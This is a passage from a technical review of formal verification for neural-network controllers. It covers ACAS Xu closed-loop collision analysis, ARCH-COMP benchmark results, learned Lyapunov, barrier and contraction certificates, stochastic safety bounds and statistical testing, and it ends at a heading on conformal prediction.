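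None of the ten properties mentions a collision. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids one.

### ACAS Xu: the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up that question. Their assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows all advice immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Each run starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range. A run is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left.

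They worked backwards from the collision, dividing the unsafe states into about 1.27 million pieces and calculating, for each piece, all the states from which the aircraft could reach it in one second. They repeated this step until no earlier states remained, which proves the piece unreachable, or until they found a state outside the system's range, from which a collision is possible. Each backward step is exact because the plant is linear when the advice is fixed for one second.

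Bak and Tran avoided bounding the networks by changing the controller slightly, so that it rounds the state before passing it to a network. All states in a small cell then receive the same advice, so running the network once per cell is enough to find it. When they found a collision, they replayed it using the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the cells smaller and searched again.

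The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one, the protected aircraft flies at 140 feet per second (about 155 km/h) and the intruder at 1,113 (about 1,220 km/h). The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the distance between the aircraft still falls to 309 feet.

In another case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the protected aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks advise a long right turn that brings it back toward that path, and the two aircraft pass within 254 feet. A calculation from the published starting state shows that they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. Bak and Tran point out that such systems are usually judged by comparing the number of near-collisions in many simulations with and without the system, and that this measure can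 improve even when the system causes some collisions itself.

Both examples combine a slow aircraft with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next considered only protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe at these speeds, which took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision in the original system. The proof applies only to a controller that includes the rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, together cover 2,400 feet between checks, more than twice the width of the unsafe zone. Neither limit affects the collisions that Bak and Tran found, because the original networks produce them and the aircraft are too close at the moment of a check.

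Random testing finds some of these collisions, but few of the unusual ones. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, and about one per 21 million when the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no collision involved a protected aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

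### Why both results can be true

The Reluplex proofs and the collisions are consistent. Each property that Katz and colleagues proved concerns the output of one network at one moment. A collision results from about a minute of successive advice, often from several networks, and from how the aircraft responds. In the first example above, the networks advise a turn, but the aircraft is too slow for the turn to help. In the second, the intruder comes from behind, so the properties about an intruder directly ahead do not apply.

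The cart shows the same difference. Its network always commands a push towards zero, and for |x| ≤ 1 the push is never larger than 0.7. Both facts depend only on the network, so they remain true for a more unstable plant, next state = 2x + u. The closed loop is then next state = 1.3x instead of 0.5x, and a cart that starts at x = 1 leaves the safe set at the first step.

Properties of a network can help prove safety if someone also proves that every controller with those properties keeps the plant safe. Katz and colleagues suggested such a combination, using earlier work on the lookup table in which researchers looked for situations where no collision can occur.

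### Results on twelve closed-loop tasks

ARCH-COMP has a category for plants with neural-network controllers, the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP. Four tools took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The table summarises the results that Sasaki and colleagues report for the 12 tasks.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | proved by all four tools |
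| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | 5 or 20 s | proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | proved by three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus previous advice | 10 s | 3 of 8 cases proved, 5 violated |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved by three tools |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | proved for one controller, violated by the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violated |
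| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unsolved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | proved for both controllers |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | proved only for a smaller starting set |

Tools have settled most of the tasks, but the proofs cover only short periods and often a small set of starting states. In the attitude task, each of the six variables starts in an interval only 0.01 wide. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than some networks that verifiers can handle when they check a network without the system it controls. In the vertical collision-avoidance task, the tools assumed a fixed rule for the pilot's response instead of covering every response the specification allows.

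In the pole-balancing task, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the enclosures too loose. CORA succeeded only on a starting set with 40 per cent of the original width in each of four variables, which is less than 3 per cent of the original volume. In the docking task, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows out of control. JuliaReach proved the property for half the original range of starting velocities.

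The timing of a controller's commands can determine whether it meets its specification. In the single-pendulum task, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and three tools proved that it meets the specification. The tool immrax instead models the command as changing continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails to bring the pendulum into the required range in time.

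The tools solved essentially the same instances in 2026 as in 2025, although some proofs became faster. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) had found that results were still improving from one edition to the next.

Training can make a larger difference than a faster verifier. The obstacle task has two controllers of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and just over two for the second. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, used reachable sets to restrict the training itself. They divided both the state space and the possible controllers into regions, and calculated where each group of controllers could take the plant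 from each region of states. During training, they adjusted the network's weights so that it never left the groups that avoid the obstacles. The trained network therefore avoids the obstacles by construction, but a separate check is still needed to show whether it reaches the goal.

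## Lyapunov, barrier and contraction certificates learned with the controller

Reachability bounds get looser and take longer to compute with every step they cover. An older method from control theory avoids this by finding a function of the state whose value changes in a known direction at every step. The verifier then checks a single step from every state in a region, and induction extends the result to all later steps.

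Dawson and colleagues describe three kinds of certificate. Lyapunov functions prove stability, barrier functions prove safety, and contraction metrics prove that a machine can follow a moving reference. Engineers long had to design them by hand for each machine. Sum-of-squares programming, a form of convex optimization, later automated the search for machines described by polynomial equations, but it works poorly when there are many state variables. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks as certificates, often together with the controller.

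### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number, much like an energy. For a closed loop with next state g(x) and target x*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require that

- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state,
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where κ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero. Since V is zero only at the target, the state must approach the target.

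The cart's closed loop takes the state from x to 0.5x at each step, so V = x² is a Lyapunov function. The next value of V is 0.25x², a fall of 75 per cent. Starting from x = 0.8, V goes from 0.64 to 0.16 to 0.04.

When V is itself a network, training could easily make it negative somewhere. Yang and colleagues rule this out by defining V as |φ(x) − φ(x*)|, where φ is a network and x* is the target, plus a term that grows with distance from the target in every direction. V is then zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, so a verifier has to check only the third condition. The formula for that condition is still long, because it contains the plant, the controller and two copies of V.

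The check is harder near the target, because both sides of the inequality approach zero. For the cart with V = x² and κ = 0.1, the verifier must show that 0.25x² − 0.9x² ≤ 0. If it bounds the two squares separately on a box from 0 to a, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.25a², which is positive however small the box is. Linear bounds on the two squares also leave a positive upper bound. With V = |x|, cutting the box at zero solves the problem, because every term is linear on each side and the bounds are exact. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN so that it prioritizes cuts at the target.

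Another option is to accept a small tolerance. In an example by Li and colleagues, κ is 0.1 and the verifier only has to show that V(g(x)) exceeds 0.9·V(x) by less than 10⁻⁶. This proves slightly less than convergence, because V may stop falling once it reaches about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. For V = x², that is a distance of about 0.003 from the target.

The same reasoning applies when a disturbance can raise the next value of V by at most ν. V then keeps falling until it is close to ν/κ, and a run that starts below a level ρ stays below it as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. For the cart with V = |x|, κ is 0.5, and a gust of up to 0.1 gives ν = 0.1. The limit ν/κ is therefore 0.2, the same value that the reachable sets approached.

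### Regions that the state cannot leave

Verifying that V decreases on one set of states proves nothing about states outside it. Suppose each step rotates a two-variable state by 45 degrees around the target and shrinks its distance by a tenth. V, the squared distance, falls by 19 per cent at every step, and a verifier confirms this on the square from −1 to 1 in both variables. But the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27), outside the square. With a more complicated plant, V might rise there and the state might never return.

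The proof therefore needs a forward invariant set. The usual choice is a sublevel set, which contains all states where V is below some level ρ. If V falls at every state in this set, V stays below ρ. In the rotation example, V < 1 describes a disc inside the square, and no run leaves it. Yang and colleagues use the part of the sublevel set that lies in a chosen box B,

S = {x in B with V(x) < ρ},

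and require in addition that the next state lies in B. Otherwise a single long step could jump out of the box to another place where V happens to be low. With both conditions, S is forward invariant and every run that starts in it converges. S is then a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states that lead to the target.

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, whereas S has a curved boundary that depends on the learned V. The solution is to check every x in B for one of two alternatives:

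- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside S and does not matter, or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

This is the same technique as enclosing a disc in a square. The verifier can repeat the check with different values of ρ to find the largest level that passes.

Limiting the cart's command to ±0.7 shows why the first alternative matters. The closed loop is still 0.5x for |x| ≤ 1, but it becomes 1.2x − 0.7 for x > 1 and 1.2x + 0.7 for x < −1. Suppose B is the interval from −5 to 5, with V = x² and κ = 0.1. The decrease condition fails when |x| is large. At x = 4, for instance, the next state is 4.1. Requiring a decrease on all of B therefore yields no certificate, although V does fall by at least a tenth wherever |x| is below 2.78. With ρ = 7.7, the two-part check succeeds. A smaller κ enlarges the certified region, up to |x| = 3.41 for κ = 0.01, but the guaranteed approach is slower.

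Earlier work required V to decrease across the whole box and, according to Yang and colleagues, then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box as the certified region. In their example, every state in a square moves a tenth of the way to the centre at each step, so the whole square belongs to the region of attraction. With V equal to the squared distance from the centre, the older method certifies only the inscribed disc, which covers 79 per cent of the square. In six dimensions, the inscribed ball fills 8 per cent of the cube.

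For continuous-time plants, Li and colleagues require V to have a negative rate of change instead of decreasing at each step. At the edges of the box, the motion must not point outwards wherever V is at or below the certified level. They also exclude a small core around the target, where the check is hardest. The result therefore proves only that every run enters the core in finite time and stays there, not what happens inside it.

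### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function is more than safety requires, because a safe machine does not have to settle anywhere. A barrier function h only has to be non-negative on the set that the machine must not leave. For continuous motion, the condition in Li and colleagues is

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0. Here f gives the rate of change of the state and ∇h lists how fast h changes with each state variable, so the left side is the rate of change of h along the motion. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. A run that starts with h > 0 keeps h above its starting value times e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

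Suppose a controller directly sets the speed of a robot that approaches a wall. Let h be the distance to the wall in metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. The robot may approach at a speed of up to αh, which is 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away.

When the controller commands a car's acceleration, the barrier function must depend on speed as well as distance to the wall, because a fast car close to the wall can no longer stop. If the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, its stopping distance at speed v is v²/10, and a suitable function is h = distance − v²/10. At 20 metres, h is negative for any speed above about 14 metres per second, so the barrier function excludes these states before the collision they lead to.

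Many papers certify a control barrier function instead, which means that at every state in the safe set some allowed command satisfies the inequality. If the command enters the plant's equations linearly and has upper and lower limits, the verifier only needs to try the extreme commands, such as full braking. This proves that a safe command exists, but not that the learned controller chooses it. (Control barrier functions mostly serve to correct a controller's commands at run time.)

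Every Lyapunov function V also gives barrier functions, because if V falls throughout the region V < ρ, then h = ρ − V rises there. A barrier function does not necessarily give a Lyapunov function.

### Contraction metrics

Lyapunov functions prove convergence to a fixed target. A drone following a route has a moving target, so a contraction metric is more useful. It proves that nearby runs of the closed loop approach each other, whatever route they follow. The cart has this property because the distance between any two runs halves at every step.

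In general, ordinary distance may grow for a while before it shrinks. A contraction metric M(x) is a matrix that weights the directions, so that a small separation δ between two runs has the squared length δᵀMδ. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, states the condition for continuous motion as

Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM ⪯ 0,

where A describes how the rate of change of the state varies with the state, Ṁ is the change of M along the motion, and "⪯ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Multiplying by δ on both sides shows that the squared length falls at a rate of at least 2λ, so the length itself falls at a rate of at least λ.

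One of Preciado's test systems shows why the weights matter. Its equations are

rate of x₁ = −x₁, rate of x₂ = −x₂ + x₁².

A small difference in x₁ pushes the values of x₂ apart, more strongly the larger |x₁| is. With ordinary distance, the condition for λ = 0.4 fails wherever |x₁| exceeds 0.6. If differences in x₁ count twelve times as much as differences in x₂ in the squared length, the condition holds for all |x₁| ≤ 2, because the steady decrease in the x₁ difference then outweighs the temporary growth in the x₂ difference.

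As with Lyapunov functions, the conclusion holds only while runs remain in the checked region. In this system, a run from (2, 2) immediately leaves the square from −2 to 2, since x₂ grows at a rate of 2. Even two runs that both stay inside may not approach each other as guaranteed, because the proof adds up small separations along a path between them, and every point of that path must stay inside too. A contraction proof therefore usually also needs a forward invariant set, such as a Lyapunov sublevel set.

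For discrete-time systems, Li and colleagues check pairs of neighbouring states directly. This avoids differentiating the network but doubles the number of inputs, because the verifier must cover both a state and its separation from the neighbouring state.

### Training on counterexamples

Most learned certificates come from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which training alternates with a search for failures:

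1. Choose initial weights for the controller and the certificate.
2. Search for states where the certificate's condition fails.
3. Add these states to the training data and adjust both networks to reduce the violations.
4. Repeat until the search finds no more violations.
5. Ask a verifier for a proof over the whole region.

In an early example, *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao used an SMT solver, which can supply both counterexamples and the final proof. According to Yang and colleagues, the approach produced only simple controllers because such solvers struggle when the plant, the controller and the Lyapunov function combine into one complicated formula. Later work used mixed-integer solvers, which can handle larger networks but need a piecewise-linear plant.

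Yang and colleagues took the slow solver out of the training loop. They search for violations with projected gradient descent, which is fast but may miss some, and verify the trained networks with α,β-CROWN. This is sound because the final proof does not depend on how the networks were trained.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the violation at a state x as the smaller of ρ − V(x) and the amount by which V falls short of its required decrease or the next state overshoots the box. It is positive only if x lies inside the sublevel set and at least one of those two failures occurs. For the cart with limited commands, take κ = 0.1 and ρ = 10. At x = 3, V is 9 and the next state is 2.9, so the next value of V is 8.41, which exceeds the limit of 8.1 by 0.31. Since ρ − V(x) is 1, the violation is 0.31.

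Training could remove all violations by making V so large that almost no state has V below ρ. The certificate would be valid but useless, like the one whose only starting state was x = 0. Both groups therefore also reward a large region during training.

Yang and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to prove stability for learned controllers that act without measuring the full state of a general nonlinear plant. Their pendulum controller measures only the angle, so a second network estimates the rest of the state from past measurements. The Lyapunov function V then depends on the state and the estimation error, and both must shrink to zero. The motor's torque is at most a third of the torque gravity exerts on the horizontal pendulum, so it can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of vertical. The proof allows for a wrong initial estimate but assumes no other uncertainty.

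Li and colleagues report that counterexample training typically needs specially designed initial weights. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, point out that it is not obvious which states to add at each round, or how many. Shi and colleagues consider the main problem to be that training removes violations at individual states, while the verifier has to bound the violation over whole boxes of states. A network with no counterexamples left may therefore still take hours to verify.

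### Training on the verifier's bounds

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Linear relaxation computes these bounds from the weights using multiplication, addition and similar operations, so the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects them.

The cart with two redundant neurons shows how counterexample training and certified training differ. The neurons' contributions cancel, but they raise the upper bound on the next state to at least 1.35. Counterexample training has nothing to correct, because the cart never leaves |x| ≤ 1. Certified training reduces the weights that push the bound above 1. Halving the two neurons' output weights leaves the cart's behaviour unchanged and allows an upper bound of 0.85, which is enough for the proof.

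A single bound over a whole region would be far too loose to guide training, so Shi and colleagues train on a set of boxes that together cover the region. For each box, the loss includes both the certified upper bound on the violation and the worst violation that a quick gradient search finds. After every pass through the data, they split each box that still fails into two, along the variable that reduces the loss most, so difficult parts of the region end up with many small boxes. When training finishes, α,β-CROWN starts from these boxes, splits the remaining difficult ones further and attempts the final proof.

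They compared the result with that of Yang and colleagues on a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's state has six variables, for position, tilt and their rates of change. In the harder version, the controller receives measurements of only part of the state, and the proof also has to cover errors in estimating the state.

| What the controller sees | Training | Verification time | Certified region |
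|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | counterexamples (Yang and colleagues) | 1.1 hours | 1 |
| Full state | certified bounds (Shi and colleagues) | 49 seconds | 16 times as large |
| Part of the state | counterexamples (Yang and colleagues) | 8.9 hours | 1 |
| Part of the state | certified bounds (Shi and colleagues) | 0.8 hours | 164 times as large |

The proofs became faster even though they cover more, which is strong evidence for certified training. However, if region size means volume, a region 16 times as large in six dimensions is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. Part of the time saved comes from reusing boxes from the training phase, and the times do not include training. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the paper, later reported a fivefold gain in verification speed on the same drone.

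Chaudhury and colleagues put reachable sets into the loss instead of a Lyapunov function. At every training step they enclose the next 20 to 40 states of the closed loop and penalise enclosures that touch an obstacle, miss the goal or have a large volume. In one test they trained two controllers for a unicycle model, one with a heavy volume penalty and one with a light one. The two drove almost identically, but the first had much tighter enclosures, so a simple verifier can prove properties of it that would take far more computation to prove for the second.

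A further penalty encourages successive enclosures to stop moving. In one run, the enclosure at step 23 fitted inside the one at step 22, so the step 22 enclosure is a forward invariant set. It is about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal region measures 1 by 1. The proof therefore shows that the unicycle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside. The largest example is a drone with six state variables that reaches its goal in 20 steps and avoids two obstacles. It can start anywhere in a cube with sides 1 unit long, a much larger starting set than in many reachability benchmarks. However, the controller commands the drone's acceleration directly, so the model leaves out tilting.

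### How far the methods have scaled

The largest system with a Lyapunov proof in Yang and Shi's experiments is a planar drone with a partly unobserved state. Dawson and colleagues mention much larger applications, including one with more than 1,000 agents, but describe learned certificates in general as approximate. An approximate certificate can help train a good controller, but it doesn't replace the final check.

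Some verifiers exploit the specific structure of barrier functions. Li and colleagues list a 2025 method by Vertovec and others among them, and consider such tools effective for their purpose but harder to transfer to other certificates. α,β-CROWN treats Lyapunov, barrier and contraction certificates all as inequalities over a box.

Researchers have mostly applied contraction metrics to smaller systems. Preciado trained metrics for systems with fixed equations and no separate controller, which makes the task easier. Each experiment was repeated from 20 different starting points.

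| System | Variables | Region | Certified runs | Size of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, polynomial metric | 2 | −2 to 2 | 19 of 20 | 4 million grid points |
| Same system, network metric | 2 | −2 to 2 | 13 of 20 | 64 million grid points |
| Damped pendulum | 2 | −1 to 1 | 19 of 20 | 160,000 grid points |
| Polynomial system | 3 | −1 to 1 | 11 of 20 | about 10,000 boxes |
| Two generators on a power grid | 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 20 of 20 | at most 8,191 boxes |
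| Same generators | 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 of 20 | at most 8,191 boxes |
| Same generators | 2 | −0.75 to 0.75 | 0 of 20 | at most 8,191 boxes |

The grid checks use a bound on steepness to cover the gaps between points. Preciado estimates that a check with 250,000 points in two dimensions would need 2.4 × 10¹¹ points in four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ in six, if the ratio between margin and steepness stayed the same. Adaptive boxes are more efficient where the condition holds by a wide margin. On three finished metrics, they needed 47 to 121 boxes and took about a tenth of a second or less, compared with three seconds for a grid. However, the two checks do not prove exactly the same margin, and in the worst case the number of boxes also grows exponentially.

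These experiments give little support for the common assumptions that a difficult system needs a neural certificate and that counterexamples improve the outcome. On the first polynomial system and the smallest generator region, Preciado found by hand a constant matrix that serves as a certificate. For the generators, a version trained on a fixed set of points certified as many runs within the original budget as the version trained with counterexamples.

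Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov have also trained contraction metrics and controllers together, using differentiable linear bounds much as Shi and colleagues do for Lyapunov functions. Preciado cites their work and does not claim to outperform it.

### Why a certificate may be missing

Sometimes no certificate exists because no controller could achieve the property to be certified. With commands limited to ±0.7, the cart cannot return from any distance above 3.5, because its drift of 0.2x per step then exceeds the strongest push. No amount of training can produce a valid Lyapunov function on a region that extends past that distance. Yang and colleagues therefore build the command limits into the controller, so that the certificate covers what the motor can deliver.

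The shape of the state space can also rule out a certificate. For example, suppose a ship should turn north from any heading, and its rate of turn depends continuously on its heading. Just east of north it must turn left, and just west of north it must turn right, so the rate of turn must be zero at some heading between these two on the way round through south. A ship that starts on exactly that heading never turns. However strong the engines are, no continuous controller of this kind can bring the ship to north from every heading, so no Lyapunov function can decrease everywhere except at north.

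A ReLU network that receives the heading as a point on a circle is continuous, so this limit applies to it. The designer can accept a smaller region that excludes the problematic heading, or let the controller jump between turning left and turning right. A jump makes the closed loop discontinuous, which complicates the proof.

If the loop converges at an exponential rate, a Lyapunov function exists. One example is the sum of the squared distances from the target over the whole future run. Each step removes the first term of the sum, so the value falls. For the cart, the sum is x² + x²/4 + x²/16 + …, or 4x²/3. For most systems nobody can write the sum as a short formula, and a small network may not approximate it closely enough. The researcher may then search a class of functions that contains no valid certificate. In the polynomial system with the growing separation, for example, ordinary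 distance fails for λ = 0.4 while a weighted distance succeeds.

Training may also miss a certificate that the class contains, or the verifier may reject a valid one. Preciado observed these two problems interacting on a coarse grid of 121 by 121 points, where the verifier required a larger safety margin than training did. Once training met its own margin, it had nothing left to improve, but the verifier still rejected the result, and 19 of 20 runs got stuck. When Preciado raised the training margin to match, the metrics became steeper, which increased the margin that the verifier required. All 20 runs failed, and in one the steepness bound grew by a factor of almost ten million. On a grid of 2,001 by 2,001 points, the same method certified 19 of 20 runs.

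The generator experiment proves that a rejected certificate can be valid. Preciado raised the verifier's limit from 8,191 boxes to 65,535 without changing the final metrics. Two metrics for the middle region, where every run had previously failed, then passed.

A genuine counterexample to a certificate's condition refutes only the certificate. In the loop that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth, every run converges. Yet V = max(|x₁|, |x₂|) rises from 1 to 1.27 on the step from (1, 1) to (0, 1.27), so it is not a Lyapunov function, although the squared distance to the origin is one. Showing that a controller is unsafe requires a run that enters the unsafe set.

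## Certificates that hold with a stated probability

The proofs described so far cover every disturbance within a fixed bound, but some disturbances have no useful bound. Gusts of wind have no firm maximum, and most drones could not be certified against a bound wide enough for the worst storm. A certificate can instead limit the probability of failure, for example to 2 per cent per flight.

Such claims can involve both chance and confidence. Chance is the randomness in the world as modelled, such as wind gusts that nobody could predict even if they knew the plant and the wind statistics exactly. Confidence is how sure a tester can be about the failure rate after a limited number of runs, given that the rate is fixed but unknown and the sample may have been lucky. A proof about a model with random disturbances involves only chance, while a series of tests involves both, as in "with 95 per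 cent confidence, at most 0.3 per cent of runs fail".

### Stochastic barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function B is small where the machine starts and large where it is unsafe. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, require that

- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere,
- B(x) ≤ η at every starting state,
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
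- from every safe state x, the average of B(next state) over the random disturbance is at most B(x) + c.

The chance of entering an unsafe state within T steps is then at most η + cT. With η = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

A gambling example shows why. Someone who starts with 2 cents, cannot go into debt and plays only games that do not favour the player has at most a 2 per cent chance of ever holding a dollar, because a higher chance would raise the player's average wealth above 2 cents. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) uses the general rule that if a supermartingale is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches a level λ is at most its average starting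 value divided by λ. B itself may rise by c per step, but B plus c times the number of remaining steps does not rise on average. This sum starts at η + cT or less and is at least 1 when the machine enters an unsafe state, so the chance of entering one within T steps is at most η + cT.

The cart gives these numbers if its next state under the controller is 0.5x + w and every state with |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe. Here w is a random gust with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. For B = x², the average next value of B is 0.25x² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001. If the cart starts with |x| ≤ 0.1, then η = 0.01, and the chance of failure within 100 steps is at most 2 per cent.

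For normally distributed gusts this bound is far too cautious, because the cart would need a gust dozens of standard deviations in size to fail. Choosing B = x⁴ lowers the bound to about 0.01 per cent. But the x² bound uses only the mean and standard deviation of the gusts, and for some distributions it is nearly exact. Suppose that w is zero except for a push of size 1 once in 10,000 steps, on average. Its standard deviation is still 0.01. A cart that starts at x = 0 then has just under a 1 per cent chance of failing within 100 steps, and the bound is 1 per cent.

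The bound grows with the number of steps, T, and reaches 100 per cent after 9,900. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that the guarantee must have a time limit if the disturbances have no maximum, because the machine will then eventually enter any unsafe region. If the disturbances are bounded, c can sometimes be zero, and the guarantee then has no time limit. Chatterjee and colleagues also describe certificates for reaching a target. If a non-negative function falls by at least a fixed amount on average at every step outside the target set, the machine reaches that set with probability 1.

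### Learned stochastic certificates

When B is a neural network, the verifier has to bound its average over all disturbances, which generally has no formula. Mathiesen and colleagues divide the state space and the range of disturbances into boxes and compute linear bounds for each box. They use the same bounds during training, as in the certified training of Lyapunov functions. For a nonlinear model of a vehicle, a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons certified an 87 per cent chance of staying safe. With polynomial barrier functions from sum-of-squares programming, the computation either certified 0 per cent or failed.

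The 87 per cent figure is a lower bound, so the vehicle may be safer, but the certificate still allows failure in up to 13 runs out of 100. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which studies plants that move continuously under random disturbances, reports that existing deep controllers often cannot achieve high probabilities. Engineers then retrain the controller and try again, with little guidance on what to change.

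These certificates also assume that the disturbances follow a known distribution. If the standard deviation of the cart's gusts is really 0.02, c is four times as large and the 2 per cent bound becomes 5 per cent.

### What a clean set of test runs proves

Testing needs no equations, only a simulator or a machine and a way to draw scenarios at random. A scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. If a fraction p of all scenarios leads to failure, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

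p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a controller completes a series of test runs without failure, a tester can state an upper limit on its failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 runs, the limit is about 0.3 per cent. The confidence refers to the test procedure, in that a controller with a higher failure rate would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test. If one of the 1,000 runs fails, the limit rises to about 0.47 per cent.

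For small p, the required number of runs is about 3/p. The table also shows how long the tests take if each run lasts an hour and 1,000 machines work in parallel.

| Failure rate to be shown | Clean runs needed | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340 years |

A fast simulator shortens these times, but its runs measure only how often the simulated machine fails. The formula does not include the number of state variables, so a test of 1,000 runs supports the same conclusion for a cart as for a walking robot. This is the great advantage of testing over reachability analysis and learned certificates.

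### Training until the test passes

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes statistical model checking, which combines simulation with statistics of this kind when there are too many states to check exhaustively. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds it into training. The algorithm makes many copies of a network with small random changes to the weights, simulates each copy on a set of scenarios and moves the weights towards the changes that worked best. It then tests the result on fresh random scenarios. If any run fails, it adds that scenario to the training set and starts again.

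The final certificate gives 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of scenarios lead to a safety violation or to a reward below a stated minimum. By the formula above, 459 clean runs would be enough, but Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000.

Their hardest task is Humanoid, in which a simulated walking figure has to move forward without falling. The certified minimum reward is 12,240, while the best *average* reward they list for a competing method is 11,888. On a task with a four-legged walker, the certified minimum is 6,505 and the best competing average is 10,133. Training the Humanoid controller took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on a single core. Competing methods need 5 to 20 hours with one graphics processor.

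Curcio and colleagues write that the figure "never falls regardless of its initial state", which is more than the certificate supports. The certificate allows one run in 100 to fail, and it covers only runs of a fixed length from the simulator's usual starting states. A fleet making 10,000 runs a day could fail 100 times a day and still satisfy it.

Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. The published proof covers only one test, but the algorithm tests a new candidate after every failure, so unsafe candidates get several chances to pass. With ten tests at 99 per cent confidence each, the chance that some unsafe candidate passes could be as high as 10 per cent, unless the procedure corrects for this. Raising the confidence of each test to 99.9 per cent limits that chance to 1 per cent and requires only 688 clean runs per test instead of 459.

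Curcio and colleagues also applied the safety part of their test to 25 publicly available controllers that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Nineteen failed, which shows that a simple test could find failures that good average rewards had hidden. Some of the 19 may fall only rarely, because even a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

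In a follow-up paper, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) tested the method on real hardware. They trained very small networks, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons, to fly a quadrotor at 50 or 100 commands per second. Some networks controlled the drone alone, and others added corrections to a conventional linear controller. In simulation, all ten correcting networks passed the test with both percentages at 1 per cent, but only seven of the ten standalone networks did. The researchers then flew the drone with the best network of each type at each command rate. It crashed with both correcting networks but completed the course with both standalone ones. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which relied on an approximate model of the drone.

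### Conformal prediction

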